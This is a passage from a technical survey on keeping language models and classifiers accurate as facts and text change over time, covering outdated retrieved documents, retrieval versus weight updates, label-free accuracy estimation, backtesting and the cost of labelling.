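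An old document can override what a model already knows. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policies, then gave models an outdated document on questions they had answered correctly without one. Llama then got 30% of these questions wrong and Qwen 37%, although the prompt did not instruct them to trust the document. GPT-5.5, a better model, still changed its correct answer on 74 of 83 medical questions.

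Dates alone did little to prevent this. In another test, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with a current date either before or after the advice had changed. The models' answers differed only slightly. But once the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama did so in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. For the 2016 article, a note that Yellen's term ended on 3 February 2018 would probably help more than the article's date.

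Many systems use a second model, called a re-ranker, to reorder the search results. *FRESCO* (2026) found that existing re-rankers often preferred detailed but obsolete documents. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, a re-ranker that favoured recent documents reduced errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate.

However, an old document may still be correct. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, rank dated facts by

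score = 0.75 · similarity + 0.25 · exp(−days/180)

where days is the time between the date of the fact and the period in the question. Suppose the record of Yellen's appointment in February 2014 has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, and the record of Powell's in February 2018 has 0.75. For a question about March 2018, Powell's record scores 0.78 and Yellen's 0.60, so the right one comes first. For a question about December 2019, Powell's score drops to 0.57 and Yellen's record comes first, even though Powell was still in office. To avoid relying on the top result alone, the system retrieves four facts and shows them to the model in order of date, so the model can see that Powell came after Yellen.

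But reading events in order is not always enough. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tested 14 models by giving them long texts in small pieces and repeatedly asking about facts that changed along the way. Accuracy fell as the texts went on, because the models often lost track of facts they had already identified.

### Updated weights compared with retrieval

Liu, Cao and Li also compared retrieval with changing the weights, using facts from January 2024 to October 2025. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whose training data ends in December 2023. Knowledge editing changes a small part of the weights to replace particular facts. The table includes the best of the three editing methods they tested. For fine-tuning, they trained only a small set of added weights.

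| Method | Facts before 2024 | New facts, one date | New facts, several dates | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 45.5% |
| Knowledge editing | 46.9% | 11.1% | 1.8% | 46.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% | 40.3% |
| Basic retrieval | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% | 45.4% |
| Retrieval with facts in order of date | 50.5% | 92.4% | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Fine-tuning taught the model many individual facts but damaged some of its existing knowledge. The fine-tuned model also failed on nearly all questions that required more than one date, such as "Who chaired the Federal Reserve at any point during 2018?", to which the right answer is both Yellen and Powell. Knowledge editing also had trouble with dates. After a series of edits about the world's richest person, the model answered "Elon Musk" for every date in the example that Liu and colleagues give, although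 the title had changed hands several times.

Basic retrieval did much better on new facts. Its low score on facts from before 2024 is misleading because the index contained only later facts and the prompt restricted the model to those. The date-ordered version also prompts the model to recall relevant earlier events. When that step was removed, GPT-4o's accuracy on the older facts fell from 64% to 6%. A developer should let the model use its own knowledge or keep older documents in the index.

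Updating the weights can still improve a system that uses retrieval. With retrieval, Han and colleagues' trained models were on average 9.1% more accurate, in relative terms, than the original models. Liška and colleagues found in 2022 that the two methods complement each other. Retrieval worked better for questions about rare names, because fewer articles competed for the top search results, while updating the weights worked better for common names. A company could add new documents to its index every day and retrain the model less often.

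None of these experiments trained a model on human-written questions about the new documents, so their results don't establish how much of the gap to gold retraining each method closes. StreamingQA used only machine-written questions for training. Its test set included 8,758 human-written questions, and monthly updates helped about as much on these as on the machine-written ones. Human-written training questions might add little for facts about who holds an office, because the article states the answer and a machine can easily turn it into a question. They could help more when documents disagree or a new rule has exceptions, because someone has to decide which answer is right.

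## Checking an adapted model without new labels, and what a few labels add

Most adaptation methods have settings to choose, such as the number of self-training rounds, the confidence threshold or the weight of the pseudo-labels. A developer would normally try several values and keep the one that works best on labelled text like the text the model will see. Without labels from the target period, the developer cannot do this or tell whether adaptation helped or hurt. When Liu and colleagues tried self-labelling on customer reviews in four languages, it lowered the score in three.

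Published results often hide this problem. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, report that most papers in the field choose between versions of a model by looking at the target labels. Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, measured how much this exaggerates the benefit. They ran six adaptation methods on 21 changes of image collection, with ten settings per method and 20 saved versions per run. They then chose one version in different ways and compared average accuracy on the target images:

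| Basis for choosing a version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target labels | 69.9% |
| Match between predictions and clusters of similar images | 66.3% |
| Accuracy on old labels | 65.6% |
| Confidence of predictions on target images | 62.1% |
| No adaptation | 63.5% |

Adaptation gained 6.4 points when target labels were used to choose among versions of the adapted model. The best way of choosing without labels gained 2.8 points, and choosing by confidence did worse than not adapting. The 2.8 points may be optimistic, because Ericsson and colleagues needed the target labels to find out which of 15 criteria was best. One criterion that other researchers had designed for choosing without labels picked versions with an average accuracy of only 34.5%.

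### Why the obvious checks mislead

Accuracy on the old test set shows whether a model still handles old text, but adaptation may improve results on new text while slightly lowering them on old text, or do the reverse. Still, Musgrave and colleagues compared a million saved image models and found that accuracy on the old test set was the best criterion for choosing a model, on average, for six of ten adaptation methods and on two of four groups of images. It performed poorly on the other two groups, and a developer without labels for the new data cannot tell which case applies.

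A model's confidence on the new text is a poor guide to its accuracy because the model can be confidently wrong, for example when it has come to assign every text to the same class. On one image task, Musgrave and colleagues found that models with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had about the same confidence score.

Agreement with pseudo-labels mainly shows how closely the student has copied its teacher. Suppose the teacher labels 70% of the new texts correctly, and the student gives the same label as the teacher on 95% of all the new texts. The student's accuracy could then be anywhere from 65%, if the teacher is right on every text where they differ, to 75%, if the student is right on all of those texts.

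A more useful check is to train a new classifier on only the pseudo-labelled new texts and test it on old gold labels. If the pseudo-labels are mostly nonsense, this classifier will do badly on the old texts too. But the check misses errors that concern only new material. For example, a teacher model might label every post containing "danced" as a post about dancing, even when the word is code for vaccination. The old test set contains no posts that use the word this way, so the mistake does not affect the result.

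### Backtesting

A developer with labels from several past periods can rehearse the whole procedure on them. Suppose there are gold labels for 2022, 2023 and 2024, and only unlabelled text for 2025:

1. The developer hides the 2023 labels and treats 2023 as the target period.
2. Every candidate method runs from start to finish on the 2022 labels and the unlabelled 2023 text. The source-only model is one of the candidates.
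3. The developer scores all the resulting models on the 2023 labels.
4. The developer repeats the exercise with 2023 as the source period and 2024 as the target.
5. The method and settings that did best in both rehearsals then run on the real target, 2025.

The developer can also set aside some of the 2023 labels to train a gold-retrained model for that year, then calculate the gap closed. The base model's pre-training data must not include text from the period treated as the future, or the rehearsal will be too easy.

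The best evidence for this approach comes from Thomas and colleagues, who tested how well past results predict the best choice for the following year. In one experiment, they pre-trained models either on all web text up to a given year or on only the last five years of it. The version that did better on the most recent yearly test also predicted the next year's text better in 97% of cases. On general web text, the version that did better on a five-year-old test was the right choice only 51% of the time, which is about chance. Old tests remained reliable on biomedical and other scientific papers.

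They found a similar benefit when choosing among existing models. Choosing by recent yearly results instead of the average over all past years made them about half as likely to pick a model more than two points worse than the best one. At monthly intervals, the latest result predicted a model's score better than the long-run average did, but choosing by it did not yield better models. Much of the error in predicting a score comes from some text being harder or easier for every model, which does not change their ranking.

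None of these experiments compared adaptation methods for classifiers with outdated labels. Backtesting also does not always work. Madaan and colleagues used it to choose the step size for their extrapolated weights, which still performed consistently worse than the latest model.

Backtesting assumes that the next change will resemble the tested ones in kind, size and speed. A backtest on Chuang and colleagues' early merger tweets could not have shown how well a method would work after the sudden switch to Disney and 21st Century Fox. A backtest during a rise in opposition to vaccines would favour training on balanced classes, which could do harm if opposition then fell. Also, a developer who tries 50 settings on two past periods will probably find one that did well in both by chance.

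### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods try to estimate accuracy on the new text directly. The simplest is to average the model's confidence, so an average confidence of 85% gives an estimated accuracy of 85%. But models are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar text.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which uses confidence only to rank texts. Let s(x) be the highest probability that the model gives to any label for text x. The method has three steps:

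1. On old labelled texts that were not part of the training set, the developer measures the model's error rate.
2. The developer finds the threshold t for which the share of these old texts with s(x) below t equals the error rate.
3. The estimated accuracy on new text is the share of new texts with s(x) at or above t.

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 old tweets wrong, and exactly 100 of its predictions on those tweets have a confidence below 0.72. The threshold t is then 0.72. Of 10,000 new tweets, 2,300 fall below it, so the estimated accuracy on the new tweets is 77%.

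The 100 old tweets below the threshold need not be the 100 that the classifier got wrong. For example, only 60 of them might be errors, with the other 40 errors above the threshold. The method requires only that, on new text, the number of correctly classified tweets below the threshold still equals the number of misclassified tweets above it.

Garg and colleagues tested it on many image collections and two text collections, for which they used DistilBERT. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Before applying the first two methods, they rescaled the model's probabilities to match its accuracy on old data.

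| Method | Amazon reviews | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Disagreement between two models | 17.9 | 16.7 |

An error of 1.6 points is small enough to be useful, but one of 7.1 points is larger than many of the gains from adaptation. Neither text collection tested a change of period. The estimates were also much worse on images of new subtypes of a known class, where the most accurate version of the method had average errors of 7 to 18 points. New text often contains similar subtypes, such as complaints about vaccine passes in a class that once held only complaints about mandates.

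### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

The method in the last row of the table uses two models that differ only in the random choices made during training, and treats the share of texts on which they disagree as the error rate. This fails when the models make the same mistakes. If both get the same 24% of texts wrong and disagree on only 6% of all texts, the estimated accuracy is 94%, while the true accuracy is 76%.

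Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model are especially likely to share mistakes, because fine-tuning changes them only a little. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a method for handling this problem. The developer fine-tunes several models and measures how often each pair agrees on old text and on new text. If the agreement rates on new text, plotted against those on old text, lie on a straight line, the models' accuracies usually lie on the same line.

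For example, pairs of models that agree on 82%, 86% and 90% of old texts might agree on 68%, 74% and 80% of new ones. Each extra point of agreement on old text then goes with 1.5 points on new text. A model with 88% accuracy on old text should therefore have about 77% on new text. (The actual method transforms the percentages first, which makes the line straighter.)

The method worked best when the fine-tuned models started with different random weights in their output layers. Changing only the order of the training examples left the models too similar. On questions about Reddit posts, the estimates were off by an average of 3.5% of the true score with different starting weights and 9.6% with different orderings. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the errors were 11.7% and 15.4%.

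### Learning from past drops in accuracy

A developer with several labelled collections can learn how large a drop in accuracy usually accompanies a given amount of change. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, did this for sentiment in 23 collections of reviews, most covering a single type of Amazon product. They trained a classifier on one collection and measured how much its accuracy dropped on others. For each of those, they also measured how easily a second classifier could distinguish the two collections using the first classifier's internal features. They fitted a straight line to these pairs of measurements and used it to predict the drop on a collection whose labels they had held back.

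The predictions were off by 2.2 points on average and 4.6 at most, compared with 5.2 and 12.8 for guessing the average drop every time. On a second task, labelling words by part of speech, the error fell only slightly, from 1.1 points to 0.9. About three labelled collections were enough for a reasonable prediction. For dated text, labelled past periods could replace the product types, but Elsahar and Gallé did not test this. Their neural networks also predate BERT-style classifiers.

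They also made the method fail by putting a tag in front of every review to identify its collection. The tag had no bearing on sentiment but made the collections very easy to separate. The method's average error rose to 4.6 points, slightly worse than guessing the average drop. A measure based on the classifier's rescaled confidence was hardly affected, with an error of 2.8 points. Dated text can contain harmless markers of this kind, such as the year in a footer or longer tweets after Twitter raised its character limit.

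### When the right label changes

All these estimates depend on the texts and the model's predictions, so they stay the same if the right label for a text changes. In the earlier example, a platform bans crude insults, which make up 20% of its posts. If a classifier was right on 95% of posts, including all the insults, its accuracy falls to 75% once the right label for insults changes. Its confidence in each post does not change, so average thresholded confidence still gives 95%. Two models trained on the old labels will also agree as often as before.

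Garg and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the change, estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best classifier for the new data. The two-worlds argument therefore applies to checking a model as well as to adapting it. They also showed that no single method can be right under both covariate shift and label shift, because the same labeled old texts and unlabeled new texts can imply different error rates in the two cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume that the right label for a given input stays the same.

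Hidden changes tend to make such estimates too favourable. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested an estimate that corrects only for visible differences between old and new mathematics problems. The estimate overstated language models' performance on two sets of altered problems, and the error was larger on the set that required different reasoning than on the set where only surface details, such as the numbers, had changed.

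### What 200 labels can show

A small random sample of labelled new text avoids these assumptions. If a model gets a share p of n sampled texts right, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on all the new text is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 labeled texts and a measured accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.8 · 0.2/200), or about 5.5 points, so the true accuracy probably lies between 74.5% and 85.5%. This is precise enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, including one caused by a changed labeling rule, as long as the annotators apply the new rule. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

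Testing two models on the same 200 texts measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely than testing each on its own sample. Suppose the adapted model is right and the old one wrong on 21 texts, and the reverse is true of 9. The adapted model is then 6 points more accurate, with a margin of about 5.3 points, so it is probably better. If the old model's accuracy is 74%, using a separate sample of 200 for each model would widen the margin to about 8 points, and the result would be inconclusive. A gain of one or two points is usually too small to confirm with 200 labels, whether the models share a sample or not.

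The sample can also be used to check class proportions. If annotators mark 80 of the 200 tweets as opposing vaccination, the true share is probably between 33% and 47%. Such a sample would have exposed the error in the earlier label-shift example, where the correction estimated the share at 23% and the true share was 40%.

Rare classes are harder to check. If 14% of tweets oppose vaccination, a sample of 200 contains about 28 such tweets. If a classifier finds 80% of them, the margin of error on that 80% is about 15 points. Macro F1 is uncertain for the same reason, since it depends heavily on rare classes.

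Collecting 200 labels is often feasible. Hakimi and colleagues paid crowdworkers 8 cents per label, and at that rate 200 labels would cost about $16. At their average pace, the volunteers who labelled the vaccine tweets could have produced 200 relevant labels in under two weeks.

### Which texts to label, and when

Labels can also serve as training examples, and recent ones usually help more. Thomas and colleagues simulated a fixed budget for cybersecurity experts who classify the causes of software vulnerabilities. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on equal numbers of examples from either all past years or only the latest year. Training on the latest year gave better accuracy on the following year in every comparison, by 2.6 points on average.

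A developer can also label the texts most likely to improve the model, such as those with new terms or uncertain predictions. These texts are not a random sample, and if they are harder than average, the model's accuracy on them will be lower than its overall accuracy. The developer therefore needs a separate random sample of labeled texts, used only for testing.

In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) estimate accuracy by linking each new example to similar ones from the previous period, and so on back to the original gold labels. The estimate becomes uncertain when the links lead to conflicting labels. Once average uncertainty passes a threshold, the system requests labels for the examples that contribute most to it.

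The method suits gradual change, and its worst-case error grows with each step. On artificial data in which the classes slowly rotated, it tracked the fall in accuracy, while confidence-based estimates largely missed it. The rotation changed the right label for a given position, so the method can sometimes track even concept shift by linking one step to the next. It would not detect a policy that changed overnight. Koebler and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and images, including yearbook portraits from several decades, but not on text.

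Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, request labels to improve a model during test-time adaptation, again with images. Their system processes images in batches of 64 and requests at most one label per batch. It requests one when the model is confident about more images than in other recent batches, on the theory that the model can then make good use of a correction. It picks the image for which the model's prediction differs most from that of a slowly updated copy.

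Labelling one image in every fifth batch, or about one in 320 images, reduced the error rate from 58.0% to 53.9% on artistic renditions of objects and from 66.8% to 59.1% on another collection. Labelling in 60% of batches worked almost as well as labelling in all of them. The system used most of its labels early, when the images were new to the model. Choosing when and what to label mattered less than having labels at all. With one label for every two batches, the system's error rate was on average only 0.4 to 1.1 points lower than that of an earlier method with evenly spaced labels.

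These results may not hold for text that takes weeks to label, because Huzaifa and colleagues found that methods of this kind get much worse when labels arrive late.

### Spending a budget on labels or computation

Adapting a model without labels still requires paying for computation. Bai, Ritter and Xu (2021), in *Pre-train or Annotate?*, compared the cost of pre-training with the cost of annotation for finding materials, equipment and other items in descriptions of scientific procedures. They paid student annotators $13 an hour, which came to $0.44 to $1.02 per sentence. Pre-training a BERT-sized model on scientific procedures cost $620.

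The table gives F1 scores for two of their tests, each comparing two ways to spend a budget. The first spends the whole budget on labels and uses the general-purpose BERT-large. The second pays for pre-training first and spends the rest on labels. Both could also use old labels from another type of scientific text.

| Budget | Lab protocols: labels only | Lab protocols: pre-training and labels | Chemical patents: labels only | Chemical patents: pre-training and labels |
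|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 |
| $1,500 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 94.1 | 94.7 |
| $2,300 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 94.8 | 95.2 |

With a $700 budget, pre-training left only $80 for labels, and spending the whole budget on labels worked better. Pre-training became worthwhile at a budget of about $775 for lab protocols and $1,085 for patents. Without any old labels, the budget needed for lab protocols rose to about $1,395, so old labels reduced the need for new ones. A company that uses the same pre-trained model for several classifiers can divide its cost among them, which makes pre-training worthwhile at smaller budgets.

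At budgets where spending on pre-training and spending on more labels gave the same overall score on lab protocols, the pre-trained model was better at finding items absent from its training labels (57.2 against 55.8), while the model with more labels was slightly better on items it had seen. New names are common in later text, which favours pre-training. But Bai and colleagues studied a change of subject, not of period, and on Reddit most of the benefit of extra text came from its subject and style rather than its date.

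Self-training is much cheaper than pre-training because it needs only repeated fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning costs about $1.95, so ten rounds would cost about $19.50, the price of labelling 19 to 44 sentences at their rates. Labelling a random sample of 200 sentences to check the result would cost $88 to $204.
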